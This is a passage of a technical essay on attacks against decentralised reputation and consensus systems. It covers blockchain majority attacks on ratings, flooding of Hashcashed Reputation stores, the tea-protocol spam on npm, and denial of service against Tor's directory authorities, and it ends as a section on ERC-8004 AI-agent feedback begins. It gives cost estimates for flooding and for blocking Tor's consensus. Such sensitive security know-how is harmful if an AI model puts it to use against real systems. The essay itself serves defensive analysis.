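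Qubic also earned about 4 per cent fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. An attack can happen even if it loses money, though designers often assume otherwise. Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have gained from the publicity, and a provider with a ruinous rating to remove would have its own reasons to accept a loss.

Ratings in a removed block aren't necessarily lost for good, because discarded transactions can usually go into a later block if they are still valid. The attacker must therefore keep excluding them, which is possible with a lasting majority of the computing power. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) describes how a cartel with 51 per cent of that power could discard every block that mentions a chosen address. If the address belonged to a critic, their ratings would never reach the record. The cartel still couldn't forge a rating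 in the critic's name, because it wouldn't have the critic's key.

Such attacks had been rare or non-existent on Ethereum, a very large blockchain, but smaller ones are easier targets. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) reports 18 attacks on four small cryptocurrencies in which someone rewrote the chain to spend the same coins twice. Six of them, all on Litecoin Cash, each replaced between 40 and 100 blocks. A new marketplace for sensor readings would probably start out small too.

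On a private blockchain, like the one in Pal and colleagues' prototype, delaying messages between miners can also help an attacker change the record. *Double-Spending Risk Quantification in Private, Consortium and Public Ethereum Blockchains* (2018) emulated a private network of ten mining pools, then diverted internet traffic to delay messages between them for seven minutes. An attacker with 27 per cent of the computing power discarded a transaction followed by 11 further blocks in 76 per cent of attempts. The same attack was almost impossible on the public Ethereum network.

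### Files that the chain only points to

Storing large files on a blockchain is expensive because so many computers keep a copy, so designers often store a file elsewhere and record only its hash on the blockchain. The sensor marketplace stores the details of a seller's service in a file on IPFS, a network that finds files by a hash of their contents. A buyer can therefore tell if someone has changed the file.

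The hash doesn't help the buyer get the original back. A file disappears if every computer holding it deletes it or goes offline, and an attacker can speed this up by flooding those computers with traffic. If the file contained evidence for a bad rating and the rated provider was its only host, the provider could delete it. The blockchain entry would then prove that a particular file had existed, but nobody could read the file.

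Paying others to keep copies helps only if they actually keep them. *A Blockchain-based Trust System for Decentralised Applications* (Truong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that a smart contract can't practically monitor storage providers or enforce their performance. It proposes a reputation system to identify reliable providers, but that system would also need protection from false ratings. *Trust-based Blockchain Authorization for IoT* (Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by assuming that enough spare copies exist. It also assumes that the blockchain is safe from 51 per cent attacks.

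### The claim of immunity to denial of service

Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues call their platform immune to floods of network traffic. They argue that an attacker would have to flood either the whole network, which is too large, or a particular node, whose address is hard to find. They add that puzzles and burned coins make it impossible to overload the system with requests.

The first part of the argument is reasonable for the stored record. If thousands of computers hold the ratings, knocking out a few won't erase anything. On Moltbook, by contrast, a single database held everything.

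But an attacker may only want to stop one buyer from reading a score or filing a complaint. The weakest sensors reach the ledger through a gateway, so flooding the gateway cuts them off while the rest of the network keeps working. An attacker could also flood the mediator in a disputed trade, and the money would stay locked until the mediator was back online.

Hiding addresses does not offer much protection either, because nodes in an open network have to find each other. Lee and Kim easily found 20 public Monero nodes to query. Monero users also connected their own monitoring nodes to Qubic's network and collected its traffic, even though Qubic was trying to keep its mining secret.

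The puzzles make a flood harder, but not impossible. In the performance tests, the harder of the two puzzle settings takes about a million attempts on average. The designers assume that miners are far more powerful than ordinary devices and can solve these puzzles fairly easily. An attacker with a miner's equipment could do so too. Puzzles hard enough to stop that attacker would also shut out more honest devices.

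An attacker can also disrupt agreement on new blocks. Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues consider a *liveness attack*, in which a miner with only 20 per cent of the computing power withholds and releases blocks to keep two versions of the chain evenly matched. Their defence replaces the single hard puzzle for each block with many easier ones. With 100 puzzles, each 100 times easier, the total work stays the same, but when someone else completes a block first, miners can carry most of their finished work over to the next one. Honest miners therefore waste less effort, and their combined work should overtake the attacker's.

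This defence doesn't help against a majority, which could stop all new ratings by discarding every block that contains transactions. Ethereum has since replaced mining with *proof of stake*, in which participants lock up coins to help decide which blocks are added. Under proof of stake, a minority can cause serious delays. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of staking, an attacker with a third of the locked coins can prevent the network from making blocks final.

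The malicious nodes in the sensor marketplace's test also carried out the attacks that the paper lists. The researchers measured how accurately nodes judged each other, but did not report how much traffic the system could withstand before it stopped working. Truong and colleagues likewise credit an earlier system with preventing denial of service because it keeps its ratings on a blockchain. Both papers support the claim of protection with an argument and give no measured limit.

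### Fees and delays

On most blockchains, someone has to pay for each rating, and the rating takes time to become secure, whereas a vote on Moltbook was free and took effect at once. In Pal and colleagues' tests, the fee for submitting a rating rose with the number of transactions. Reading a score through a trust provider also cost money.

Fees for submitting ratings can bias them, because a satisfied customer gains nothing by paying to leave one, while a colluder expects to profit from it. Pal and colleagues suggest rewarding customers for their feedback, but colluders would also collect the reward for each fake trade.

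An attacker can keep honest devices' ratings off the blockchain by offering miners higher fees, without taking any computer offline. In the sensor marketplace, a weak device waits for a miner to accept its request. If none does within a set time, the device either offers a higher fee or gives up. The attacker would have to keep paying, but might need to do so only during the few hours when it was cheating customers.

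Pal and colleagues' prototype handled just over 60 ratings a second. Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues count about 26 billion connected devices in 2020. If each filed one rating a day, that would be about 300,000 ratings a second, or about 5,000 times what the prototype handled. The prototype ran on a laptop, though, so its speed doesn't show the limits of a full-sized network. In the sensor marketplace's own tests, capacity grew in step with the number of nodes, up to ten.

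The prototype added a block about every 12 seconds. Ethereum users at the time commonly waited for 12 blocks, or nearly two and a half minutes at that rate, before treating a transaction as settled. A customer buying a car part can wait that long, but a device may buy readings every few seconds. A seller that starts to cheat could serve many more buyers before the first bad rating was settled.

### Ratings that nobody can delete

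A permanent record of ratings also shows who bought what from whom. Participants use pseudonyms, but anyone who links a pseudonym to a household or company can read its whole trading history. In the sensor marketplace, sellers are supposed to read this history before they approve a buyer. Moeinzadeh Mirhosseini and colleagues accept some loss of privacy so that devices can choose among many scoring formulas.

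Designers can put less information on the public ledger. In their review, Putra and colleagues consider blockchain safe for storing evidence only once personal information has been removed. Their access-control design keeps sensitive details about devices on separate private blockchains but calculates the scores in public. Pal and colleagues record that a transaction took place but leave out its content. This protects the customer but gives other people less evidence for judging whether a rating is fair.

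Permanence also makes mistakes hard to correct. A customer may rate the wrong provider, or a thief may use a stolen key to sign a hundred false ratings. Moltbook's operators could delete the post that Wiz had altered, but on a blockchain the victim can usually just add a correction, which helps only if the scoring formula takes it into account. The formula also needs a rule about who may correct a rating. If the rater's key is enough, a thief who has it can cancel honest ratings too, and a provider can pressure its critics to withdraw theirs.

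One compromise is to keep the text of a review in an outside file and put only its hash on the blockchain. The person who holds the file can then delete a libellous review or one that reveals private information. But a provider that controls or bribes the holder can also have an honest review deleted.

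## Hashcashed Reputation and the tea protocol: flooding a system with records

Flooding a system with records can permanently erase existing ones, because a store with limited space has to discard something when it is full. The damage can outlast that of a network traffic flood, the danger for Tor's directory authorities, which makes records unreachable only while it continues.

Suppose the computer that stores the 14 negative reports about P has room for 1,000 reports and deletes the oldest first. P submits 1,000 reports about providers it has invented. Every new report has a valid signature and none mentions P, but the computer deletes all 14 negative reports to make room for them.

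Other simple rules do little better. If the computer refuses new reports when it is full, P can fill it in advance, and later complaints never get in. If it drops reports at random, P has to send more, but a flood five times the size of the store leaves less than 1 per cent of the old reports. The store needs to rank reports by a criterion that an attacker can't easily meet.

### A reputation made of computing work

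In *Hashcashed Reputation with Application in Designing Watchtowers*, Rahimpour and Khabbazian (2020) rank records by proof of work, which is evidence that someone spent computing effort. Their system is for markets in blockchain services, with the *watchtower* as the main example.

If Alice and Bob often pay each other in Bitcoin, they can open a payment channel, a kind of joint account. They privately exchange signed updates of how much each owns. If Alice goes offline, Bob can cheat by publishing an old update that gave him more money. Alice then has a limited time to publish a transaction that gives her the whole account. She can pay a server called a watchtower to watch the blockchain and publish that transaction for her, but Bob may try to bribe it to do nothing.

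Each server chooses its own public key as its identity. To build a reputation, it looks for a number, called a *hashcash*, that produces a hash with many leading zero bits when combined with the server's identity and the market's. The server's reputation is the number of these zeros. A server can only find a good hashcash by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the average number of tries. Ten zeros take about 1,000 tries, and 36 take about 69 billion. Checking a hashcash takes only one hash.

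Customers' opinions don't affect the score, so ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing are useless. A server can lose its reputation only through a *proof of breach*, which combines the contract it signed with evidence from the blockchain that it failed to act. One valid proof reduces the reputation to zero, unless the server compensates the client, who then releases a secret that cancels the proof. A server can still whitewash by taking a new identity, but it must redo all the work.

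The work also makes bribes less attractive. If a server might be offered bribes on up to ten contracts at once, a client with $100 at stake should hire it only if its reputation cost more than $1,000 to build. The bribes would then be worth less than the reputation the server would lose.

This works only if anyone can verify a failure. Bitcoin's public record shows whether a watchtower responded in time, but no such record shows whether P sent back a garbage file or a sensor gave a wrong reading.

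### What it costs to fill the store

Storage nodes keep the servers' identities, hashcash and any proofs of breach. A full node accepts a new record only if it has a higher priority than the lowest-priority record already stored, which the node then deletes. A record's priority is the reputation of the server it concerns, so a proof of breach against a highly reputable server outranks one against an ordinary server.

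To displace every honest server's record, an attacker must fill the node with records that rank at least as high as the best honest one. If the node holds *M* records and the top honest reputation is *r*, this takes on average

M × 2ʳ hashes,

or twice that if a tie favours the record already stored. Rahimpour and Khabbazian give an example with M = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion records, and r = 36. The attacker then needs 2⁷⁶ hashes. A node with room for 2²⁰ records, about a million, needs only 2⁵⁶.

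The design accepts any cryptographic hash function "such as SHA-256". Bitcoin mining also uses SHA-256, so mining machines are a reasonable comparison, although they would help an attacker only if they could process the format of the market's hashes. The table compares the speed assumed in the paper with that of the Antminer S21, a mining machine introduced in 2023 and since surpassed by faster ones. The S21 computes about 200 trillion hashes a second and draws about 3.5 kilowatts.

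| | 2⁴⁰ records | 2²⁰ records |
|---|---|---|
| One machine at 10 trillion hashes a second | 239 years | 2 hours |
| One Antminer S21 | 12 years | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 Antminer S21s | 4.4 days | Less than a second |
| Electricity for the S21s at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $37,000 | 4 cents |

The paper gives 170 years for the first entry, which is too low for the speed it assumes, and calls the attack impractical. Time is a poor measure, though, because an attacker can divide the work among many machines. An electricity bill of $37,000 might not deter a large competitor. The larger store is also unrealistic, because at one kilobyte per record it would need about 1,100 terabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the smaller one.

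But a reputation of 36 is also unrealistically low. An S21 can produce it for a tiny fraction of a cent, so no careful client would trust such a server with money. If the best honest server had spent $1,000 on its reputation, filling even the smaller store with records of that rank would cost about $1 billion. So the reputations that protect clients against bribery also protect the store, provided that servers compete to build them.

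The formula gives the price of removing *all* honest records, including the best server's, which is the last to be displaced. A flood costing about $1 million could displace the record of a new server that had spent $1 on its reputation. A proof of breach against that server would be just as easy to displace.

Another attack needs less computation. The formula assumes that every record needs its own proof of work, but all proofs of breach against one server share that server's priority. An attacker could build a single identity with a top reputation, sign many contracts with itself and break them all. In the paper's example, the main work would fall from 2⁷⁶ hashes to 2³⁶, which a personal computer can do in a few hours.

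Rahimpour and Khabbazian consider a version of this attack in which a server tries to bury a proof of its own breach. They argue that the server would gain nothing, because it could start afresh with the new identity instead. This answers the case of a cheating server that wants to stay in business, but not that of a rival who wants to erase honest servers' records. A node could largely prevent the rival's attack by keeping only one proof of breach per server, since one is enough to reduce a reputation to zero. If the server settled that one, its other victims could submit theirs again.

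Resubmission also limits the damage from any flood. Victims have a reason to keep their proofs, and competitors have one to spread them, since competitors gain the offender's customers. Rahimpour and Khabbazian conclude that at least one node will always be willing to store and share each record. But a client still has to find that node before hiring the server, and flooding the better-known nodes makes this harder.

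### Weak devices and strong attackers

Proof of work hard enough to deter a well-equipped attacker can shut out honest participants with weak devices, just as the puzzles in the sensor marketplace can. Finding the 36 zeros takes a personal computer a few hours and an S21 about a third of a millisecond.

One reply is that participants can rent mining power instead of using their own devices. Rahimpour and Khabbazian expect servers to do this when it is cheaper, so a small server could pay roughly the same price per hash as a large one. The server also does the work for its reputation in advance, and clients only have to check it. They accept that a few powerful servers may dominate the market. They aim for honest service at low fees and don't promise a large number of providers.

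This reply is less convincing for the victims of a breach. Nodes need time to verify each proof, so an attacker could overwhelm them with fake ones. To prevent this, Rahimpour and Khabbazian suggest requiring a small proof of work with every submission. If a victim's phone computes a million hashes a second, it needs about a second to produce a proof of work with 20 zeros, but an S21 could produce roughly 190 million of them in that time. The requirement would slow down an attacker with ordinary computers but hardly affect one with mining machines. A fee, like the transaction fee for filing feedback in ERC-8004, is the same whatever hardware the sender uses, though it is harder on the poor.

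### A reward for empty packages

Publishing on npm, the main registry of reusable JavaScript code, is free. Each package lists the other packages it needs, called its dependencies. From early 2024, people flooded the registry with empty packages that depended on each other, because a separate project had promised to pay for dependencies.

That project was the tea protocol, founded by Timothy Lewis and Max Howell, the creator of the software installer Homebrew. It was meant to reward the developers of widely used open-source software, who often earn nothing from it. A developer registers a package with tea and adds a file, tea.yaml, that links the package to a cryptocurrency wallet. The protocol pays tokens according to the package's *teaRank*, a score that rises with the number of packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

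TeaRank is based on PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust, but it counts dependencies, which are much weaker endorsements than the successful downloads EigenTrust counts. *What happened to tea* (2026) points out that a new package name is free and that adding a dependency takes one line in a file. Registering a thousand packages therefore paid better than registering one, and making them depend on each other raised their scores further.

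The exact formula for teaRank is secret, but ordinary PageRank shows how empty packages can inflate a score. Every page starts with the same small score and passes on 85 per cent of its score to the pages it links to. If a package with no dependents scores 1, a package with 1,000 empty dependents that depend on nothing else scores 1 + 0.85 × 1,000, or 851. In EigenTrust, 1,000 such newcomers would add nothing, because only pre-trusted peers start with any trust to pass on.

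In February 2024, tea opened a trial version in which users earned points that would later become tokens. The flood of spam packages started almost immediately. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports the security company Phylum's finding that 613,000 to 667,000 of the roughly 890,000 new packages on npm over six months were tea spam.

AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports a large new wave in late 2025. Amazon researchers started using a new detection rule on 24 October and had identified more than 150,000 packages by 12 November. The packages had little or no original code. They contained tea.yaml files with wallet addresses, depended on each other in circles, and came from several coordinated accounts that used automated tools. Unlike ordinary malware, they did not steal anything from people who installed them.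 OSV's *MAL-2025-168805* (2025), a public database record for one of the packages, gives their purpose as inflating developers' reputation scores.

*Over 46000 fake npm packages flood* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the script behind part of this wave published a package under a newly invented name every 7 to 10 seconds. At that rate, one copy of the script could publish roughly 9,000 to 12,000 packages a day. *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) disputes some reports' description of the script as a worm, a program that spreads between machines by itself, because somebody had to start it by hand and the packages it published came from about a dozen accounts created for the purpose.

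Estimates of the flood's size vary widely. Snyk's *Automated package publication incident indonesianfoods* estimates that this script published only 4,000 to 5,000 packages and attributes the larger figures to multiple versions of the same package. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Amazon's count, since each package Amazon reported received its own identifier.

Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, searched a March 2025 copy of the whole registry, made before the second wave came to light. They classified a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had at most 350 downloads a week and was tied to tea directly or through other spam. They found 207,101 such packages from 5,442 accounts. Of the 50,953 packages registered with tea, 98.6 per cent were likely spam. Only seven registered packages had more than 100,000 downloads a week, so the project had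 attracted very few of the developers it was meant to reward.

### What the flood displaced

The spam pushed honest packages out of rankings, though the registry didn't delete any to make room for it. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025), Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues used a stricter test for spam and found 71,710 fake packages. These took 532 of the top 1,000 places in a ranking of npm packages by how many others directly depend on them. Researchers have used similar lists as samples of trustworthy software, for example to test malware detectors. When Swierzy and colleagues also counted indirect dependents, no fake package made the top 1,000, because genuine popular packages have enormous numbers of them.

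TeaRank also counts indirect dependents, but fake packages still ranked high in tea's own ranking. Swierzy and colleagues checked the projects with the highest scores in the trial version and found that npm no longer offered most of them or had replaced them with a security placeholder. Those that still had records had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

The protocol monitored how many packages depended on each registered one and how long the chains between them were, and flagged a package as possible spam if either figure passed a secret threshold. Wyss and colleagues doubt that this would stop spammers who publish slowly enough to imitate natural growth. They recommend checking dependents against downloads and other signs of use. Downloads are also easy to fake, but faking several measures at once takes more work. Swierzy and colleagues suggest starting from projects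 known to be genuine and looking for dependencies that lead from them to the project in question, which is similar to EigenTrust's use of pre-trusted peers.

Most of the burden fell on npm, which had no part in the reward scheme but had to store and deliver the packages. Security companies had to scan them. A developer who installed one would also download all its direct and indirect dependencies.

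### What the registries and the protocol changed

When Wyss and colleagues took their copy of npm, 93.8 per cent of the likely spam was still online, more than a year after the flood began. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the packages from the late 2025 wave after researchers reported them. In a statement to The Hacker News, GitHub mentioned manual reviews and automated detection but no new limit on publishing. RubyGems, a registry for the Ruby language that received similar spam in 2024, tightened its publishing limits and blocked the accounts responsible.

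According to *What happened to tea*, in November 2025 the protocol stopped distributing rewards for the affected period and promised new anti-spam rules. In a May 2026 filing, the Tea Association, the Swiss non-profit that governs the protocol, reported that it had used identity checks and device fingerprinting to remove fake users from the trial. It also planned to link developers' rewards to the cryptographic keys they use to sign code, and to charge a transaction fee for registering a package.

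Identity checks make it harder for one person to collect rewards under many names. Signing keys add little by themselves, since anyone can create any number of them. A registration fee helps only if it is higher than the expected reward for a fake package, and it applies only to packages registered with tea. Three-quarters of the spam that Wyss and colleagues found was unregistered and was there to raise the scores of the registered packages. With a fee, a spammer could register fewer packages and give each one more dependents, which would leave npm with just as much to store.

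If npm itself limited publishing, or required a fee or some computation for each new package, the restriction would also cover the supporting packages. If publishing took ten minutes of computing on an ordinary laptop, a developer with one new package a month would hardly notice, while 150,000 packages would take one laptop almost three years. A spammer with 100 rented machines could still finish in about ten days, so even this requirement would deter spam only if the expected reward was small.

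Spammers had spent more than two years working for tokens they could not yet sell. When trading opened in June 2026, the price fell by 75 per cent in the first official hour, and a week later it was about 90 per cent below its first-day high. The collapse may discourage further spam more than the new rules do, but it also reduces what honest developers can earn.

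## Tor's directory authorities: blocking agreement on which relays to trust

Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet. A user's program, the *client*, sends traffic through three *relays*, which are computers run by volunteers. The first relay sees the user's address but not the destination, and the last sees the destination but not the user's address. If one party runs all three, it can link the user to the destination, and the user is no longer anonymous. Anyone can set up a relay, so an attacker can add many of its own, which is called a Sybil attack.

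A small group of servers, the *directory authorities*, assesses the relays. Once an hour they vote on a shared list called the *consensus*. It gives each relay's capacity and labels such as Fast, Stable or BadExit, and clients use high-capacity relays more often. The relays are the providers, the authorities are the raters, and the list contains the scores. Users don't rate anybody, and they trust the authorities because Tor's software has their names and keys built in.

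On 13 November 2026, Tor removed the keys of bastet, one of its nine directory authorities, because of a "potential compromise", according to the *tor daemon Changelog*. Three days later, the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) listed eight authorities and 9,414 running relays. The authorities often disagree. For example, moria1 counted 8,928 running relays while longclaw counted 9,436, and moria1's threshold for the Fast label was about ten times as high as the others'.

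In early versions of Tor, each authority signed its own list of relays, and clients trusted the latest list they had downloaded. One lying authority could then mislead clients about the whole network, so adding authorities made Tor less secure, as the Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3* explains. Later, clients collected several lists and believed whatever more than half of the authorities agreed on. But clients with an unusual set of lists stood out, which put their anonymity at risk. The authorities now combine their votes into one list, which all clients are supposed to use.

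### One hourly round

Relays regularly send the authorities signed descriptions of themselves. The authorities then take ten minutes to produce a new list, in four steps of two and a half minutes each:

1. **Vote.** Each authority sends the others a signed summary of the relays it knows.
2. **Fetch missing votes.** An authority that lacks a vote asks the others for a copy. It refuses any vote that another authority tries to upload late.
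3. **Sign.** Each authority combines the votes it has. A relay needs the support of about half of them to get on the list. The majority decides its labels, and its capacity is the median of the measurements. The authority signs the result and sends its signature to the others.
4. **Fetch missing signatures.** Authorities ask each other for any signatures they lack.

The list is valid if more than half of all the authorities have signed it. Some relays then download it and pass it on to clients. The relays can't change it without invalidating the signatures, and there are too many copies for an attacker to block them all. The weak point is the calculation of the list, which depends on a few servers with public addresses.

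According to the Tor Project's *Outline* of the protocol, authorities refuse late votes because a slow authority's vote might reach only some of the others. They would then calculate different lists, and perhaps no list would get enough signatures. The deadline makes such splits less likely, but a delayed vote may have no more effect than a missing one.

### Five minutes of overload

The protocol relies on *bounded synchrony*, the assumption that every message arrives within a fixed, known time, which Tor sets at 150 seconds. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, show that an attacker can exploit this assumption by overloading five of the nine authorities with traffic during the first two steps. The other four then can't collect the five votes they need, and the round fails. The attacker doesn't have to run a relay or an authority.

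Removing bastet protected the list from a possibly corrupt voter but made the vote slightly easier to block. A majority of the remaining eight authorities is still five, so overloading four is enough to prevent one.

Luo and colleagues ran Tor's directory protocol with nine authorities in Shadow, a network simulator, and imitated a flood by restricting the bandwidth of five of them. They varied the number of relays from 1,000 to 10,000 and looked for the lowest bandwidth at which a round still succeeded. Because every vote describes every relay, the bandwidth needed grew in proportion to the number of relays. With 8,000 relays, each authority needed about 10 megabits per second. An earlier study by Jansen and colleagues had estimated that a flooded server would have 0.5 megabits per second left.

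Luo and colleagues use that study's prices for rented attack traffic to estimate that blocking one round would cost about 7 cents, and every hourly round for a month $53.28. These estimates are probably too low. They assume that each authority has a connection of 250 megabits per second, but two authorities sustained 400 during an overload in 2020. Authorities also try again after half an hour when a round fails, so the attacker would have to strike about twice as often. The monthly cost would still be only a few hundred dollars.

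The simulation leaves more doubt about whether a real flood would have this effect. It showed that a round fails when authorities have too little bandwidth, but did not test whether rented traffic would get past the authorities' defences. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of those defences is unknown.

One failed round does little harm, because clients keep using the previous list. A list is the newest for one hour and valid for three, and Tor's specification lets clients use it for another 24 hours if they can't get a newer one. Mathewson (2020) added this rule to the text in *Update dirspec to reflect REASONABLY_LIVE_TIME*. Luo and colleagues instead write that clients stop using a list after three hours, which would bring down the network. Under the specification, an attacker would have to block every round for about 27 hours. Clients would then stop building connections even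 if every relay still worked.

At the estimated prices, causing 27 hours of failed rounds would cost an attacker only a few dollars. The extra day protects Tor mainly by giving the authorities' operators time to respond.

### Overloads in 2020 and 2021

In January 2020, the authorities had trouble agreeing on lists of relays. In *Directory authorities DDoSed by consensus fetches* (2020), Tor co-founder Roger Dingledine traced the problem to computers in many thousands of places that were downloading the full, uncompressed list directly from the authorities. Two authorities were sending 400 megabits per second and still couldn't reliably exchange votes with the others.

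Dingledine offered the operators a patch that made authorities answer relays and other authorities first, and planned to have them refuse requests that didn't seem to come from real Tor clients. The Tor Project marked the problem as fixed in May. But in July, a user reported in *Dirauths still using excessive bandwidth as of July 2020* (2020) that most authorities were still under heavy load.

The overload returned in early January 2021. On 10 January, the authorities failed to produce a list for several rounds in a row. Ordinary clients kept using an old list, but *onion services* stopped working. These are websites and other services that hide their location and are reachable only through Tor. A client and an onion service use the list to work out which relays store the service's contact details. As Dingledine reported in *v3 onion services unusable for a few hours today* (2021), the current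 version of the software did not attempt this without a valid list.

Goulet's *hs-v3*, a note on the software change that fixed this, describes an attack that blocked new lists for more than five hours, but the disruption may have been accidental. In a Tor Project (2021) mailing-list discussion, Dingledine called torpy, an independently written Tor client, "a good bet" for the cause. Torpy did not keep copies of relay information, so it downloaded the same data repeatedly.

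A new overload on 27 January looked "definitely intentional" to Dingledine, who wrote in *New attack on the dir auths (Jan 27)* (2021) that the authorities had failed to produce several lists. He prepared a temporary fix, but most of the operators were asleep, so he left them to install it the next day. The Tor Project's *Disruption of v3 onion services and consensus building* (2021) records that the disruption lasted 30.5 hours, longer than the 27 hours a list can last. Neither account reports that the whole network went down.

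### Agreeing without a deadline

Giving authorities more time to vote would not help much, because an attacker could prolong the flood. Repeating the vote until it succeeds could be dangerous, because some authorities might accept the result of one attempt and others the result of the next, leaving two different lists in circulation.

An attacker who could produce two valid relay lists could deceive selected users. *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol* (Luo, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single corrupt authority could do this. Suppose the eight honest authorities are divided four to four over some detail of a relay. The corrupt authority sends one vote to the first four and a different vote to the rest, so each group signs a different list. It can then make both lists valid by adding its own signature. It can publish one list and give the other, which may include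 many of its own relays, only to its victims.

In 2023, Tor added a detector, developed by the same researchers, that collects the votes each authority has received and checks them for irregularities. It can raise an alarm but can't prevent a split, and an attacker who takes over the detector can hide one.

The protocol that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2025 assumes only *partial synchrony*, meaning that messages may be delayed for an unknown time but eventually get through. It works as follows:

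1. Each authority sends its signed vote to the others. It waits for all nine votes, or continues after a set time if it has at least seven.
2. Each authority tells a temporary leader which votes it has received, identifying each by a short hash.
3. The leader proposes which votes to count. For each vote it includes, it must show signatures from at least three authorities that hold a copy. To leave one out, it needs signatures from three authorities that did not receive it, or proof that the sender signed two different versions.
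4. The authorities agree on the proposal using an existing agreement protocol. If the leader fails or takes too long, another takes over. The rules for changing leaders prevent two attempts from producing different results.
5. Authorities fetch any votes they still lack, calculate the list and sign it.

The long votes can take as long as they need in step 1, and only the short hashes have to arrive promptly later on.

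Luo and colleagues tested a prototype in the same simulator, with these results:

| Situation | Current protocol | Proposed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Five authorities cut off for five minutes | New list 35 minutes after the attack ends | New list about 10 seconds after the attack ends |
| Authorities limited to 0.5 megabits per second | No list | A list after about 15 minutes |
| 9,000 relays, 20 megabits per second | Works | Works, about 5 seconds slower |

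A few extra seconds hardly matter in a procedure that now takes ten minutes. The greater cost is that the new protocol tolerates only two faulty authorities out of nine, while the current design is meant to tolerate four. An authority can't tell whether a missing vote comes from a slow but honest colleague or from a corrupt one that never sent it. If *f* of the *n* authorities may be faulty, it can't safely wait for more than *n* − *f* votes. Up to *f* of those may be dishonest, and the honest ones must still outnumber them:

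n − 2f > f, so f < n/3.

With nine authorities, this allows two faults, and the seven votes then include at least five honest ones. With eight authorities, the limit is still two, while a majority rule allows three, so Tor would now lose less fault tolerance by switching than it would have with nine.

The same calculation shows that the proposed protocol also has a weakness, since it needs seven working authorities and cutting off three would stop it for as long as the attack lasted. The attacker would have to block them completely, because the prototype still worked at 0.5 megabits per second. The attack would also have to be continuous, which takes about seven times as much total attack time as blocking five authorities for five minutes every hour. Luo and colleagues aim only to make the attack more expensive, and it remains possible.

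### What the Tor Project has done since

Luo and colleagues reported the problem to the Tor Project on 30 December 2024 and had received no direct reply by the time they wrote their paper. At that time, Arti, Tor's new software written in Rust, had no code or published plan for directory authorities.

The Tor Project has since published a plan, *Arti supports directory authorities*, that keeps the current protocol. Developers will move the existing voting procedure to Arti, check that it gives the same results as the old software, and add protection against denial of service. The plan does not mention votes without fixed deadlines. In September 2026, gabi (2026), in *Arti 2.6.0 released*, described the work on authorities as still in progress.

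Tor has also strengthened the existing software. A release on 28 October 2026 limited how many requests for directory information a client can send to a relay through one connection path. Another, on 13 November, fixed the limits on individual clients, which had counted every IPv6 address as a separate client even though a single network can switch between an enormous number of addresses. Reputation systems face the same problem of easily created identities. Tor now counts a whole block of addresses as one client.

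Such limits help against programs that ask for too much data, but not against a flood that fills an authority's internet connection, because the traffic has already used up the bandwidth by the time the software can reject it.

The October release also caused a flood by accident. It removed outdated information from the directory, and older clients that couldn't handle the change all sent requests to the same servers at once. Tor issued an emergency release for the authorities a week later. That release also doubled the limit on how much data an authority can fetch, because nine votes together could exceed 16 megabytes even when compressed.

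### When an agent can't read a score

An agent that can't get a current score can carry on without one, refuse to deal, or use an old copy. In January 2021, Tor's ordinary clients used an old copy, while its onion services stopped working without a current one.

Carrying on without a score most benefits an attacker with a bad record. If Tor clients accepted relays from any source during an outage, which they never do, an attacker could block the vote and then offer its own relays. P, the provider that returned a garbage file, would benefit in the same way if B hired it without a score.

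Refusing to deal without current scores protects an agent from bad providers, but it lets an attacker shut down the whole market by blocking the scores. Dingledine suspected that the attackers of 27 January might be targeting onion services because these services refuse to use an old list of relays. A software fix was ready by then, but it worked only if both the client and the service had installed it. Refusal can also expose users to other risks, because someone who can't connect through Tor may visit the same website without any protection.

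An old copy lets honest providers keep their customers, but an attacker can exploit the delay before clients learn of misconduct. If the authorities discover a malicious relay but can't publish a new list, clients may keep using the relay for up to 27 hours. A provider in a market could build a good record, block the scores and then cheat everyone until the old copies expire. New honest providers would get no customers in the meantime. Old copies can also cause problems when agents hold different versions. Goulet notes that a client with a new list may still be unable to reach an onion service that has an old one, but the service would not have worked at all under the previous rule.

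The best choice depends on how much B loses when a job is done badly and whether the outage is likely to be part of an attack. Suppose B gains 1 from a job done well and loses 10 from one done badly. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What B does during the outage | Chance of a good job | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Hires a stranger without a score | 70% | −2.30 |
| Refuses to hire anyone | – | 0 |
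| Relies on an old score of 0.95 | 95% | +0.45 |
| Relies on the same score, with a 5% chance that the provider caused the outage in order to cheat | 90.25% | −0.07 |

The old score is worth using if the outage is an accident, but refusing becomes the better choice once B puts the chance of an attack at just over 4 per cent. B will find this chance hard to estimate, since even Tor's developers disagreed about whether the overload of early January 2021 was an attack.

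B can reduce the risk by using old bad scores for longer than old good ones, because a provider with a bad score yesterday is probably still a poor choice today. An attacker could exploit this rule by bad-mouthing an honest competitor just before an outage, which would make the false score last longer.

B can also hire only for small jobs until the scores return. If B lost only 1 on a bad job instead of 10, it would gain about 0.8 on average by hiring the suspected provider, and 0.4 even by hiring the stranger without a score.

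## ERC-8004: fake feedback in a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents a public place to keep feedback and leaves the scoring to whoever reads it. Unlike Tor, it has no official scores, so an attacker has no vote to block. But nobody checks the feedback as it comes in, and most of it so far looks fake.

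The standard is for agents that hire other agents run by strangers. Its designers came from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one team's copy of the code.

### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004 defines three *registries*, each of them a smart contract.

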